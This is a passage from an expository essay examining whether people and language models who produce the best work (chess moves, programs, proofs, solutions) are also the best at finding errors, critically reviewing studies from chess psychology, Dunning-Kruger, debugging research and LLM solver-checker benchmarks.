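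Each player saw six positions, three from real games and three with the pieces scattered at random. The real positions had 22 to 26 pieces and offered both sides equal chances, so that neither good nor bad lines would be obvious. The players had three minutes per position to think aloud and choose a move. The experimenter then read each line back and asked whether it had turned out well, badly or neutrally for the player.

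For the main analysis, Cowley and Byrne used the real positions and compared five masters (a grandmaster, two international masters and two FIDE masters, a lower title) with five novices picked at random. These ten players had considered 218 lines, and in half of them the player had stated every move for both sides. Cowley and Byrne had the engine Fritz 8 evaluate the final position of each complete line. They counted a line as a genuine falsification if both the player and Fritz judged it bad for the player, and as confirmation bias if the player judged it good but Fritz judged it bad.

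| Average number of lines per player | Masters | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Player and Fritz both say bad (falsification) | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Player says good, Fritz says bad (confirmation bias) | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| All verdicts that match Fritz's | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| All verdicts more favourable than Fritz's | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| All verdicts less favourable than Fritz's | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The masters falsified their plans more often than the novices did (p = .039), but the difference in confirmation bias was not statistically significant (p = .094). The masters also chose better moves. Their moves left them 0.3 pawns ahead on average in Fritz's evaluation, while the novices' moves left them 1.2 pawns behind.

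The last three rows of the table add up to 11.8 complete lines per master and 8.6 per novice, so falsifications made up 27% of the masters' complete lines and 14% of the novices'. The masters also examined more lines, 122 against 96, which gave them more chances to find a refutation, but this explains only a little of the difference in the number of falsifications. Nor were the masters simply more pessimistic, since they were too harsh on 15% of their lines and the novices on 14%.

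The figures also show roughly how often the players rejected wrong answers. The masters recognised as bad 16 of the 24 lines that Fritz judged bad, and the novices recognised 6 of 19. These counts exclude lines that the players called neutral.

The main result, though, compares only 16 falsifications with 6, from ten people. The p value of .039 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about .078, above the usual threshold of .05. The players also gave their verdicts after choosing a move, so some may have judged a line bad because they had already rejected it. Fritz 8 couldn't score half of the lines because they were incomplete or unclear.

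The study is modest evidence that stronger players are better at refuting their own plans. It doesn't show that refuting is a separate skill, because the masters were better at proposing too. The groups were more than 700 rating points apart, so the masters would probably be better at both even if the two skills were only loosely related. Finding one player who is better at proposing and another who is better at refuting would be more likely among players with similar ratings, and the study didn't compare such players. It also covers only the players' own plans, so a master who misses flaws in those might still be excellent at finding flaws in an opponent's.

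### A familiar move can hide a better one

A player can also go wrong by choosing a good move and missing a better one. In *Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave chess players problems with two solutions, a familiar one and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution stopped even experts from finding the better one, and reduced their performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect.

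Searching for refutations wouldn't help here, because the familiar move works. Its only fault is that a better move exists, and a critic can show this only by finding it. The effect is therefore a failure to come up with the better move, which criticism can't fix unless the critic starts from different ideas.

The stronger the experts were, the less the familiar solution affected them, so the experiments don't show that expertise makes people inflexible or that less experienced players should check experts' choices. As in Cowley and Byrne's study, higher-rated players did better. The experiments also show how much one player's performance can vary between positions that look equally hard, depending on what comes to mind first. A rating averages over these differences.

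### Does a single rating fit every player?

The first section described three Go programs that beat one another in a cycle. Ratings can't represent such a cycle, and Balduzzi and colleagues give an exact test for when they can represent a set of results. Write p(A,B) for the probability that A beats B. Ratings reproduce all the probabilities only if, for every three players,

ln(p(A,B)/p(B,A)) + ln(p(B,C)/p(C,B)) + ln(p(C,A)/p(A,C)) = 0.

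Players who form a cycle always fail this test, but players who don't can fail it too. In the first section's example from Bertrand and colleagues, the favourites win 51%, 99% and 51% of their games. The three terms are then 0.04, 4.6 and −0.04, which sum to 4.6, far from zero.

Balduzzi and colleagues address this by giving each player two numbers, a and b, in addition to the rating. The prediction for player 1 against player 2 depends on the rating difference plus a₁b₂ − b₁a₂. Rock, paper and scissors, for example, would get equal ratings, but their pairs (a, b) would point in three directions 120 degrees apart, so that each beats the next. For eight Go programs, adding these numbers reduced the total prediction error from 0.85 to 0.35 and gave the right favourite in all three pairings of the cycle. Some improvement was inevitable because every program had two extra numbers.

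Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, prove that enormous cycles exist in any game that lets players exchange enough signals before the result is settled. In the proof, each player uses its early moves to spell out an identity number and then looks up in a table whether to win or lose against that opponent. The table can contain any pattern, including a cycle. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such players and Go for at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Nobody plays like this, so we can infer little from the proof about how common cycles are among people who are trying to win.

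Czarnecki and colleagues therefore also tested nine games, including Connect Four, StarCraft II and Go on a 3 × 3 board. For most of them they generated about 1,000 programs of varying strength, some of which played to lose. They sorted the programs into layers, so that each layer as a whole did at least as well as any layer below it. Programs in the same layer can beat one another in cycles, so a large layer is a sign of many competing styles. The layers were largest at middling strength and shrank towards both extremes, like the shape of a spinning top. This is probably because very strong players leave few weaknesses for a particular style to exploit, and there are few ways to lose to everybody.

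Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, analysed over a billion online games between people. They too found a spinning top, with the most cycles at ratings between 1300 and 1700. But they compared whole rating bands rather than individual players, which averages out individual styles. Neighbouring bands score close to 50% against each other, so chance alone could create some of the cycles. Where two bands had no games against each other, they used the result that Elo ratings predict. Such predictions cannot produce a cycle, and missing games are most likely at the highest and lowest ratings, where few people play. Part of the spinning top may therefore come from the method.

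Cycles seem to matter little among very strong engines. Zahavy and colleagues chose training opponents using several methods designed for games with cycles, but none clearly beat simpler methods. The researchers suggest that chess is close to transitive.

A consistent rating doesn't show that chess strength is a single skill. If results depended on the sum of a player's skill at proposing moves and skill at refuting them, ratings could fit the results perfectly even if the two skills were unrelated. The rules of chess and the time available determine how much each skill counts towards winning. A rating ranks players by how well they do in games, and two players with the same rating may have different mixes of the two skills.

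### The stronger player may solve fewer puzzles

Puzzles can reveal such differences. Zahavy and colleagues tested engines on five sets. In four of them, the engine must find the best move or sequence of moves. In the fifth, the Penrose set, named after the physicist Roger Penrose, it must only judge whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss, so this set tests verification. The conventional engines had 20 minutes per move, and AlphaZero had a comparable search of 100 million simulations. "Team" refers to ten varied AlphaZero players, and player 0 is usually the best of them.

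| Puzzle set (number of puzzles) | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 15 | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team, one answer | Team, any player right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Test Suite (1,088) | 97.4% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Lichess (560) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 93.7% | 96.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | 73.9% | 87.6% | 66.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Challenge (15) | 46.7% | 51.3% | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% |
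| Penrose (53) | 32.2% | 56.6% | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |

AlphaZero beats Stockfish 8 in matches, but Stockfish 8 solved more puzzles in all four sets that require finding moves. AlphaZero did better only on the Penrose set, which requires judging positions. The engines' ranking therefore seems to reverse between finding moves and judging positions, and the same reversal appeared when they had less time. The evidence is thin, because the difference on the Penrose set is about seven positions, many of them variations on the same few ideas. The other sets may also favour Stockfish, since it was used to check the solutions to at least two of them. Stockfish 15, a better engine, beat AlphaZero on all five sets, so the reversal disappears when it replaces Stockfish 8.

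The Penrose set contains many fortresses. A fortress is a position in which one side has far fewer or weaker pieces but can't lose, because the other side has no way to break through. A person may see this from the blocked pawns alone. An engine that gives the extra pieces a high score can search millions of lines without making progress and still rate the position as winning for the stronger side. According to Zahavy and colleagues, people can solve most of the positions that engines misjudge, despite being much weaker players. This reverses the usual ranking, but people collected these positions because engines misjudge them, so the result is little evidence of how often engines go wrong in ordinary games.

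AlphaZero can learn to judge fortresses. A version with less training solved only 3.6% of the Penrose set. When Zahavy and colleagues let it start practice games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, it solved 96%. But when they trained it on one of Penrose's two original positions and its variations, and tested it on the other, it solved only 12%. Its weakness with fortresses comes from what it has practised, and practice on a narrow set of positions transfers poorly to others.

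Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of ten chess players within one network. Player 0 learned only to win, while the other nine also earned a reward for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. On Hard Talkchess, player 0 solved 68% of the puzzles, while the team solved 84%, counting every puzzle that at least one player solved. In a separate test on the Lichess puzzles, varied teams solved more than the best player did with the same number of attempts, so the team's advantage doesn't come only from having more attempts.

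The team then has to choose one answer without knowing the solution. Zahavy and colleagues' rule relies mainly on how highly each player values its own best move. On Hard Talkchess, the rule kept 58% of the team's advantage over player 0. On the Challenge set it kept none, and on the Penrose set it did slightly worse than player 0 alone. The team often produced the right move but failed to recognise it, so better checking would have helped more than proposing more moves.

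The players also differed in ordinary games. Zahavy and colleagues had each of them play AlphaZero from 74 openings, chosen to give one side an advantage, with about a tenth of a second per move. Player 0 had the best overall score, 54.25%, but it wasn't the best player in any single opening, nor was it the best with White or with Black. Player 2 came second with 54.22%, a difference far smaller than the margin of error, so player 0's first place is little evidence that it was the stronger of the two.

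The specialisation, in contrast, was real. Zahavy and colleagues used one set of games to pick the best player for each opening, then tested those choices on separate games. Choosing players by opening raised the lead over AlphaZero from 30 rating points to 50. Anyone relying on a single ranking of the ten players would have chosen player 0 for every opening and missed the extra 20 points.

### What people can still add to engines

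Chess players using engines have sometimes lost because they checked too little. In the eighth game of the 2004 world championship match, Vladimir Kramnik followed preparation that an engine had judged to be winning. As Zahavy and colleagues retell the story, Peter Leko had let an engine calculate for longer, saw that a mating attack would refute Kramnik's plan, and won.

People have also beaten engines by leading them into positions they evaluate wrongly. In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura blocked the position against Rybka, then the top engine, and offered it material until it pressed too hard and lost. Such wins have become rare, and the weakness is shrinking. The Stockfish team says version 18 detects stalemates and evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, but gives no solve rates.

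Correspondence chess is the natural place to look for anything humans can still contribute. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them consult engines. A good player might notice a fortress, choose which lines deserve a longer search, or steer the game towards positions that the opponent's engine misjudges. *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* reports on a recent event in Chess960, where the starting position is shuffled, making memorised openings much less useful. Seven finalists played each other twice between August 2022 and June 2026. The usual tie-breaks, starting with the number of wins, did not settle the standings, so the organisers added one that favoured the lower-rated player.

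We would expect close results if the players added almost nothing to their engines' play, but also if the players were equally skilled. A better test would match players using engines against an engine running alone, with the same hardware and the same number of days per move. If the assisted players won more games than they lost, people would still be adding something, even though none of them could beat the engine without help.

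## Do people who produce the best work also find the most errors?

Cowley and Byrne's chess masters chose better moves than the novices and also refuted more of their own plans. This should be normal if, as Kruger and Dunning argued in their well-known paper *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the skills behind good work are often "the very same skills necessary to evaluate competence in that domain". Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar writes ungrammatical sentences and, for the same reason, can't see what is wrong with them. If this holds generally, ranking people by the quality of their work should give nearly the same order as ranking them by the errors they find.

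### The case for a single skill

Kruger and Dunning gave tests to Cornell University students and asked them to guess their percentile rank among their classmates. A student at the 62nd percentile scored higher than 62% of the others. Three of the tests had definite right answers.

| Test | Students | Bottom quarter, actual | Bottom quarter, own guess | Top quarter, actual | Top quarter, own guess |
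|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, law school questions | 45 | 12th | 62nd | 86th | 68th |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 61st | 89th | 70th |
| Logic, card problems | 140 | 13th | 53rd | 90th | 79th |

These numbers measure self-assessment, which isn't quite the same as judging answers. Two follow-up experiments come closer to measuring that. In one, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back some weeks after the grammar test and graded five classmates' tests, estimating how many of the 20 questions each classmate had got right. The top students' estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.66 on average, and the bottom students' at 0.37. Over the five tests, the top students were off by a total of about 9 questions and the bottom students by about 17.

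The other follow-up used the card problems. Each problem shows four cards and a rule, for example that every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other, and the student has to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule. After answering ten problems, half of the students read a short lesson on checking such rules, while the other half did something unrelated. Everyone then marked each of their own answers right or wrong. Students who had read the lesson marked 9.3 of the ten accurately on average, compared with 6.3 for the rest. In the bottom quarter, the figures were 9.3 and 3.5.

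Bottom-quarter students who read the lesson cut their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, close to their actual score. Top-quarter students who read it became more confident, and rightly so, which shows that the lesson didn't just make everybody doubt themselves. This is good evidence that knowing how to solve these problems helps people judge answers to them. Learning to solve problems improved judgment much less in the small language models that Chen and colleagues trained, and two of them barely improved. This may be because Kruger and Dunning's students received an explicit method, which they could reapply to each of their old answers.

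### The statistical objection

The usual objection to Kruger and Dunning is that the pattern in the table would appear even if weak students were no worse than strong ones at judging their own performance. According to Scientific American, the lowest scorers guessed they had beaten 62% of the test-takers and the highest scorers guessed 68%, so the two groups' guesses hardly differ. If every student had guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter in the law school test would have overestimated themselves by 53 points (the real figure was 50) and the top quarter would have underestimated themselves by 21 (the real figure was 18).

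The blog post *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* objects that the supposed effect is the difference between a student's guessed rank and actual rank. Because that difference is calculated from the actual rank, the two will be related even if the guesses are random.

Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a purely statistical effect would make the top and bottom students equally wrong, whereas the bottom students were much further off. But this holds only if guesses centre on the 50th percentile. People tend to think they are better than average, and when the typical guess is the 65th percentile, the statistical effect alone puts the bottom group further off than the top group.

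Their training experiment is a better reply, because random guessing can't explain why a lesson in logic lowered the bottom students' estimates and raised the top students'. But one of its measures has a similar flaw. A student who marks all ten of their own answers as right gets a marking score equal to their test score. Among the students who had no lesson, test scores and marking accuracy were strongly related (a standardised coefficient of 0.75), but this flaw accounts for some of that relationship.

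The grading of classmates' tests avoids this problem, since students judged other people's answers. It also allows a rough estimate of how often the two rankings disagree. If the grading scores in both groups were roughly bell-shaped and equally spread, the published test statistics imply that a random student from the bottom quarter would grade better than a random student from the top quarter about three times in ten. That is a lot for groups from opposite ends of the class. Many of these reversals must be noise, because each student graded only five tests, but the two rankings are imperfectly correlated and far from a single ordering.

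The tests were also likely to make the two skills look like a single skill. They didn't require students to write an essay or explain what was wrong with one. In the grammar test, students decided whether an underlined phrase was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it, so even the "production" half was mostly error-spotting. A grader who compares a classmate's answers with their own is solving the test again, which gives the best solver an advantage, as the section on why the skills separate showed.

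Kruger and Dunning accept that the argument has limits. When good work requires something besides knowledge, such as physical skill, people can judge it well without being able to do it. Their examples are basketball coaches who can't dunk and art appraisers who lack the steady hand for calligraphy. A coach could plausibly rank above a star player at judging play and below them at playing, but this reversal is fairly uninteresting for a debate about intelligence because the coach plays worse for lack of height or a good jump.

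### Good programmers who are poor debuggers

Programming is a better test because writing a program and debugging it, which means finding and fixing its errors, are both intellectual work. Teachers have long suspected that some students can write programs but can't debug them. *Current Status and Perspectives of Debugging in the K12 Classroom* (Michaeli and Romeike, 2019) draws on studies by Ahmadzadeh, Fitzgerald and others to argue that debugging is a distinct skill. These studies found that good debuggers are typically good programmers, but that being good at programming doesn't guarantee being good at debugging.

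This asymmetry does not by itself show that programming and debugging are separate skills. In a class of 100 students with one underlying ability, 50 might count as good programmers and only the best 25 as good debuggers, because the debugging test was harder. Every good debugger would then be a good programmer, while half of the good programmers would be poor debuggers, even though both tests rank the students identically. The asymmetry shows only that fewer students reached the passing score for debugging than for programming, and researchers choose both passing scores.

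A rank reversal requires someone from the rarer group, the good debuggers who are not good programmers. Suppose the class has five of them, so that 20 of the 25 good debuggers are also good programmers. The other 30 good programmers are better than each of these five at programming and worse at debugging, which makes 150 reversed pairs. That is about 3% of all pairs in the class, although there could be more reversals within each group. The word "typically" in Michaeli and Romeike's summary allows for such students, but any pair of imperfect tests would produce a few by chance.

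The most informative result comes from one of the studies, in which 21 programming students at seven colleges and universities each wrote a program and then debugged another one. They found 70% of the bugs and fixed 97% of the bugs they found. Fixing a bug means writing correct code, which is generation, so these students could nearly always generate the correct line once they knew which line was wrong. Their trouble was almost entirely in locating the fault.

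Michaeli and Romeike also describe an experiment by Allwood and Björhag that more cleanly separates finding errors from producing good work. Some undergraduates received written hints about debugging and others didn't. Both groups put about the same number of bugs into their programs, but the group with the hints removed significantly more of them. The hints may not have taught a lasting skill, since they may work like a checklist that helps only while students have it.

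Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly report in *A Think-aloud Study of Novice Debugging* that the good programmers who debugged badly in the study by Ahmadzadeh and colleagues had not understood how the program was structured. The students blamed this on somebody else having written the code. Katz and Anderson likewise found that students take longer to understand a program they didn't write. If that is the main reason, the students lacked knowledge of one particular program and might debug their own code well. Most debugging tests use other people's code, so they measure how well people understand unfamiliar code as well as how well they find errors.

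Understanding alone isn't enough, because debugging is a small scientific investigation in which the programmer observes a failure, proposes a cause, tests it by experiment and revises it until it explains what went wrong. Beginners often skip the middle of this process. Whalley and colleagues describe earlier studies in which students changed code by trial and error, or printed the same message from both branches of a program and so couldn't tell which branch had run. Some deleted correct code because it looked suspicious, a mistake that would be missed by a score that counts only the bugs found.

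The two skills are at least partly separable in programming, and specific training can raise one without the other. These studies don't provide a good estimate of how many pairs of programmers really rank in opposite orders on the two skills. For that, researchers would need to report each student's score on both tasks and repeat the tests to separate lasting differences from luck.

### Mathematicians disagree about which proofs are valid

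Skill at judging proofs is harder to score than skill at debugging, because there is no program to run. Annie and John Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, asked eight undergraduate mathematics students to judge four attempts by other students to prove that if the square of a whole number is a multiple of 3, so is the number. The eight students' first verdicts were right only 46% of the time, no better than chance. After they had reread and discussed the arguments in an interview, they were right 81% of the time.

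The students can't have improved that much within one interview by learning much more mathematics. They seem to have had most of the knowledge they needed but not to have used it on the first reading, when they paid more attention to surface features than to whether the argument established the theorem. They were able to criticize proofs better than they did by default. We can't tell from this whether the best proof writers among them were also the best judges, and eight students would be too few to find out.

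Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of undergraduates and research mathematicians while they read purported proofs. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more than the students did, apparently to work out why each line followed from the one before. Even so, the mathematicians sometimes disagreed with one another about whether a short argument was valid.

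The disagreement was substantial in a larger study. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Grading Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument in undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted the argument a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their verdict.

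If these mathematicians had merely overlooked a flaw, they should have changed their minds when somebody pointed it out. They seem instead to have seen the same step and disagreed about whether a proof may leave it unexplained. This difference in standards makes critics hard to rank. A pure mathematician who rejects the argument finds one more "error" than an applied mathematician who accepts it, and which of them is the better critic depends on whose standard is right. The same difficulty arose when GPT-5.5-xhigh, a strict language model, rejected valid proofs over conventional omissions. So a reversal between two experts in proof-checking may come from a disagreement about standards, even if the two are equally skilled.

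### People test other people's ideas more severely than their own

A third explanation for why people miss errors, after missing knowledge and different standards, is that the work is their own. Researchers can study this with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The experimenter has a rule in mind and says that the numbers 2-4-6 fit it. Players propose other triples, hear whether each one fits, and announce the rule when they think they know it.

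Most players guess something like "even numbers ascending in twos". They try 10-12-14 and 16-18-20, hear "yes" each time, and confidently announce their guess. But the rule is "any ascending numbers". A player who tried 5-10-15 would also hear "yes" and realise that the guess was too narrow. Only 21% of Wason's players got the rule right at their first announcement. Cowley's *Hypothesis Testing* describes the same behaviour in a computer-simulated universe, where people who suspected that triangles stopped particles kept firing at triangles. The shape made no difference, which they could have found out by firing at something else.

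Cowley and Byrne (2005), in *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth*, asked whether people are better at falsifying somebody else's hypothesis than their own. They invented a player called Peter, whose hypothesis was "even numbers ascending in twos", and asked volunteers to test it. They counted a test such as 5-10-15 as an attempt to falsify only if the volunteer expected it to fit the experimenter's rule. A volunteer who expects to hear "no" is trying to confirm that the numbers have to be even, and would refute the hypothesis only by accident.

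In the first experiment, 16 volunteers knew the real rule and so knew that Peter was wrong. 90% of their tests could expose his mistake, compared with 22% in another group of 16 who didn't know the rule. People can therefore produce a counterexample easily enough when they already know that an idea is wrong, but they find it hard to suspect an idea that keeps passing its tests. This is a little like the students who could fix almost every bug they had located.

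The second experiment tested the effect of owning a hypothesis. None of the 32 volunteers knew the real rule. Half of them heard that "even numbers ascending in twos" was Peter's hypothesis, and the rest heard that it was their own.

| | Peter's hypothesis | "Your" hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying tests that could expose the mistake | 32% | 7% |
| People who abandoned the hypothesis | 62% | 25% |

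The difference in the tests wasn't statistically reliable. It is also less impressive beside the first experiment, where people testing Peter's hypothesis without knowing the rule managed only 22%. The difference in how many people abandoned the hypothesis is more solid, but it is only 10 of 16 people against 4 of 16. Cowley and Byrne report p = .016 for it, which corresponds to a one-tailed test. A two-tailed exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about .07.

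Another gap in the design is that every volunteer in the second experiment tested a false hypothesis, so a person who distrusts anything Peter believes would look like an excellent critic. Telling good judgment from general distrust would have required giving some volunteers a true hypothesis.

On the other hand, the manipulation was very weak. The volunteers hadn't thought of the hypothesis themselves, and their only reason to be attached to it was hearing the word "your". If that is enough to make people less critical of an idea, a hypothesis that somebody has worked on for a year should be much harder to give up.

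### Rejecting one's own argument

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier, 2016), participants solved reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments about the same problems that were presented as other people's, although one was their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument (56% in one experiment and 58% in another).

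They rejected their own arguments more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so they were not simply hostile to strangers. Believing that someone else had written the argument made them better at telling good reasoning from bad. The person, the problem and the argument all stayed the same, so those who now rejected a flawed argument already had the knowledge and ability to find the flaw when they first accepted it, but hadn't used them.

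Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain this by arguing that people evolved to reason mainly so that they could persuade others and evaluate others' attempts to persuade them. Someone making a case can start with the first decent argument that comes to mind and improve it if the listener objects, which takes less effort than preparing for every objection in advance. Listeners have more to lose, because accepting a bad argument means being misled, so they check carefully. If this is right, people check their own work less carefully because they can rely on others to find the errors.

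The experiment fits this explanation well but doesn't establish the evolutionary part. People might also be less critical of their own arguments because they enjoy being right, or because rereading their reasoning brings back the thoughts that made it convincing. The last possibility resembles the case where an agent checks its work by solving the problem again and repeats its mistake.

Having written the work can also help a person find its errors. Programmers know what their own code is meant to do and how the parts fit together, which the students who debugged other people's programs did not. Authors therefore know more about their work but are less inclined to doubt it, and which of these matters more will depend on the job. When a long program visibly fails, its author may well be the best person to find the cause, since it is already clear that something is wrong. An outsider has the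 advantage when an argument looks fine. Expertise can also make up for some of the author's bias, as with the chess masters who recognised two thirds of their own bad lines.

How well a person criticises a piece of work depends on whether it is their own. If everyone is equally lenient on their own work, the ranking of critics stays the same, but it can appear to reverse. Suppose two colleagues each catch 70% of the errors in other people's reports but only 40% in their own. If both check a report by the better writer, the worse writer catches 70% of the errors and the author 40%, so their manager concludes that one is better at writing and the other at criticism. If both had checked the worse writer's report instead, the better writer would have looked better at both.

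## Do the language models that solve best also criticise best?

People tend to go easy on their own work, so a fair comparison of two critics must give both the same work by someone else. This is hard to arrange with many people but easy with language models, because researchers can have every model answer the same questions and judge every other model's answers thousands of times.

In these experiments, the models that solve best are usually among the best critics. Sometimes a weaker solver is the better critic, but several of the published reversals are small or disappear when researchers reword the task.

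### Solving and checking mostly improve together

Zhou and colleagues used 15 models, from the small Gemma2-2B to GPT-4o, as both solvers and checkers. They took 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Every checker judged answers from all 15 models, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers where possible.

Across all the problems, better solvers were better checkers, and the relationship was roughly linear. The researchers then sorted the problems by difficulty, measured by the average success rate of the 15 models. On medium problems, with success rates of 40% to 50%, the correlation between solving and balanced accuracy was above 0.9.

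Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and by the rule of thumb from the first section, a correlation of 0.9 would still leave about 15 of those pairs in opposite orders for solving and checking. The correlation is also high partly because the models differ so much in strength. Gemma2-2B is worse than GPT-4o at nearly everything, as the chess novices were worse than the masters at both proposing and refuting. Among models of similar strength, solving ability probably predicts checking ability less well.

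The relationship was weaker on hard problems. In mathematics, better solvers were better checkers only up to a point, and checking levelled off at about 65% balanced accuracy. On hard questions about short texts, solving ability explained almost none of the differences in checking accuracy. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of hard mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they were almost equally good at checking answers to those problems.

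On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy on the checking test differed by about ten points. This isn't a reversal, because the solving test was too easy to separate the two models. A harder one might well have ranked them in the same order as the checking test.

### Models often check by solving the problem again

Checkers accepted more of the correct answers when the problems were easier, but for most models difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they rejected. This is roughly what we'd expect if they check by solving the problem again and comparing results.

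The checker in the earlier example solves 80% of the problems and, when both it and the original solver are wrong, repeats the original mistake one time in ten. If the problems get so hard that it solves only 20%, it accepts only 20% of correct answers, down from 80%, but still rejects 92% of wrong ones, down from 98%.

Zhou and colleagues looked for direct evidence by having GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's explanations of its verdicts. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own solution, so it was working out its own answer in at least those cases. The true share is probably higher, because this count leaves out every case where GPT-4o solved the problem correctly.

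This way of checking can be worse than tossing a coin. If the checker always gets a three-option question wrong, it never accepts a correct answer. It also picks the same wrong option as a mistaken solver half the time, so it rejects only 50% of wrong answers, and its balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options, it would repeat the solver's mistake only one time in nine, and its balanced accuracy would be 44%. The researchers found scores below 50% on the hard short-text questions, some of which have three options.

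### Strong models make errors that are harder to catch

The share of errors a checker catches depends heavily on which model made them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers in mathematics, but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. The two Qwen models come from the same developer and may miss some of the same errors, but nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern.

Weak models often contradict themselves, make simple arithmetic mistakes or stop without giving a final answer. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini examine nearly 100,000 wrong answers, it found fewer of these obvious faults in the stronger models' work. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so no later step looks wrong.

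A critique score therefore means little unless readers know whose mistakes were in the test, and two models can be ranked as critics only if they judged the same errors. A model that rejects 60% of one set of wrong answers may be a better critic than one that rejects 75% of another set.

Checking answers can also help weaker solvers catch up with stronger ones. On one group of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o removed the answers it judged wrong, the gap fell to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes.

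### One rating for answering, another for setting questions

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) worried that people may soon be unable to write questions that separate the best models, or to check the answers. So they had eight models test one another in mathematics. Each model wrote a question on each of 44 topics and supplied its own answer. The other seven looked for errors in it, and one valid objection removed the question.

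The models then answered one another's surviving questions. The model that wrote the question either accepted the answer or stated what was wrong with it. The answerer won if the questioner accepted the answer or made an objection that failed. The questioner won if its objection held up or the answerer couldn't answer at all.

The researchers fitted these results with a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same mathematical form as Elo. The chance that model b succeeds on question i by author a is

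1 / (1 + e^−(β_b − α_a − δ_ai)).

Here β_b is b's strength at answering, α_a is a's strength as an author, and δ_ai is how much harder this question is than a's usual ones. Each model gets two ratings, one for answering and one for authoring. If β_b is 2, α_a is 1 and the question is typical of its author, so that δ_ai is 0, the answer succeeds 73% of the time.

The two ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 and a Kendall's tau of 0.47. Tau is the share of pairs of models that both ratings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Eight models make 28 pairs, so about seven pairs were reversed. For instance, Llama 4 Maverick ranked notably higher as an answerer than as an author, while GPT-4o ranked notably higher as an author.

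A quarter of all pairs is a lot, but a model's rating as an author isn't a critique score, because an author can win by posing a hard question or by spotting an error that others would miss. Marro and colleagues considered giving each model a third rating for critique alone and found that the results couldn't support it. An answer can survive because the question was easy or because the author missed a real mistake, and the recorded result is the same in both cases. The first should lower the author's rating for setting questions, and the second should lower its rating for critique.

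They later measured critique separately by asking a stronger model, GPT-5.4, whether it agreed with each model's critiques.

| Model | Correct answers | Critiques GPT-5.4 agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 98.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.4% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 96.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 96.7% | 94.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.5% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4o | 39.1% | 88.3% |
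| Phi-4 | 31.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.7% | 95.3% |

Llama 4 Maverick beats GPT-4o in both columns, so their swap doesn't seem to come from critique. A much stranger result is that GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the worst solver, ranks second as a critic, ahead of Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2. Taken literally, this would be the largest rank reversal in the literature.

The agreement rate in the table, A, probably doesn't measure how well a model finds errors. Marro and colleagues also report a standard score called F1 for each critic, and all eight F1 scores are within about 0.001 of 2A/(1 + A). F1 takes that value when the critic and GPT-5.4 never agree on one of the two possible verdicts. The most likely explanation is that the comparison includes only objections, so A is the share of a model's objections that were valid. If so, a critic could score 100% by raising one safe objection and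 missing every other error.

The critics missed some errors. GPT-5.4 compared pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question and found that the answers contradicted each other in 160 of 3,779 pairs, so at least one answer in each of those 160 pairs must be wrong. Between 14% and 19% of pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5 were contradictory, compared with almost none of the pairs among the four strongest models.

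Weak models did well at the narrower job of deciding whether somebody else's objection was right. Normally a panel of models judged each objection after a short debate, and a person made the decision when the panel disagreed. When a single model took the person's place, the ranking of answerers barely changed (correlation at least 0.98), even if that model was GPT-3.5. Marro and colleagues also found that each model's decisions mostly matched people's.

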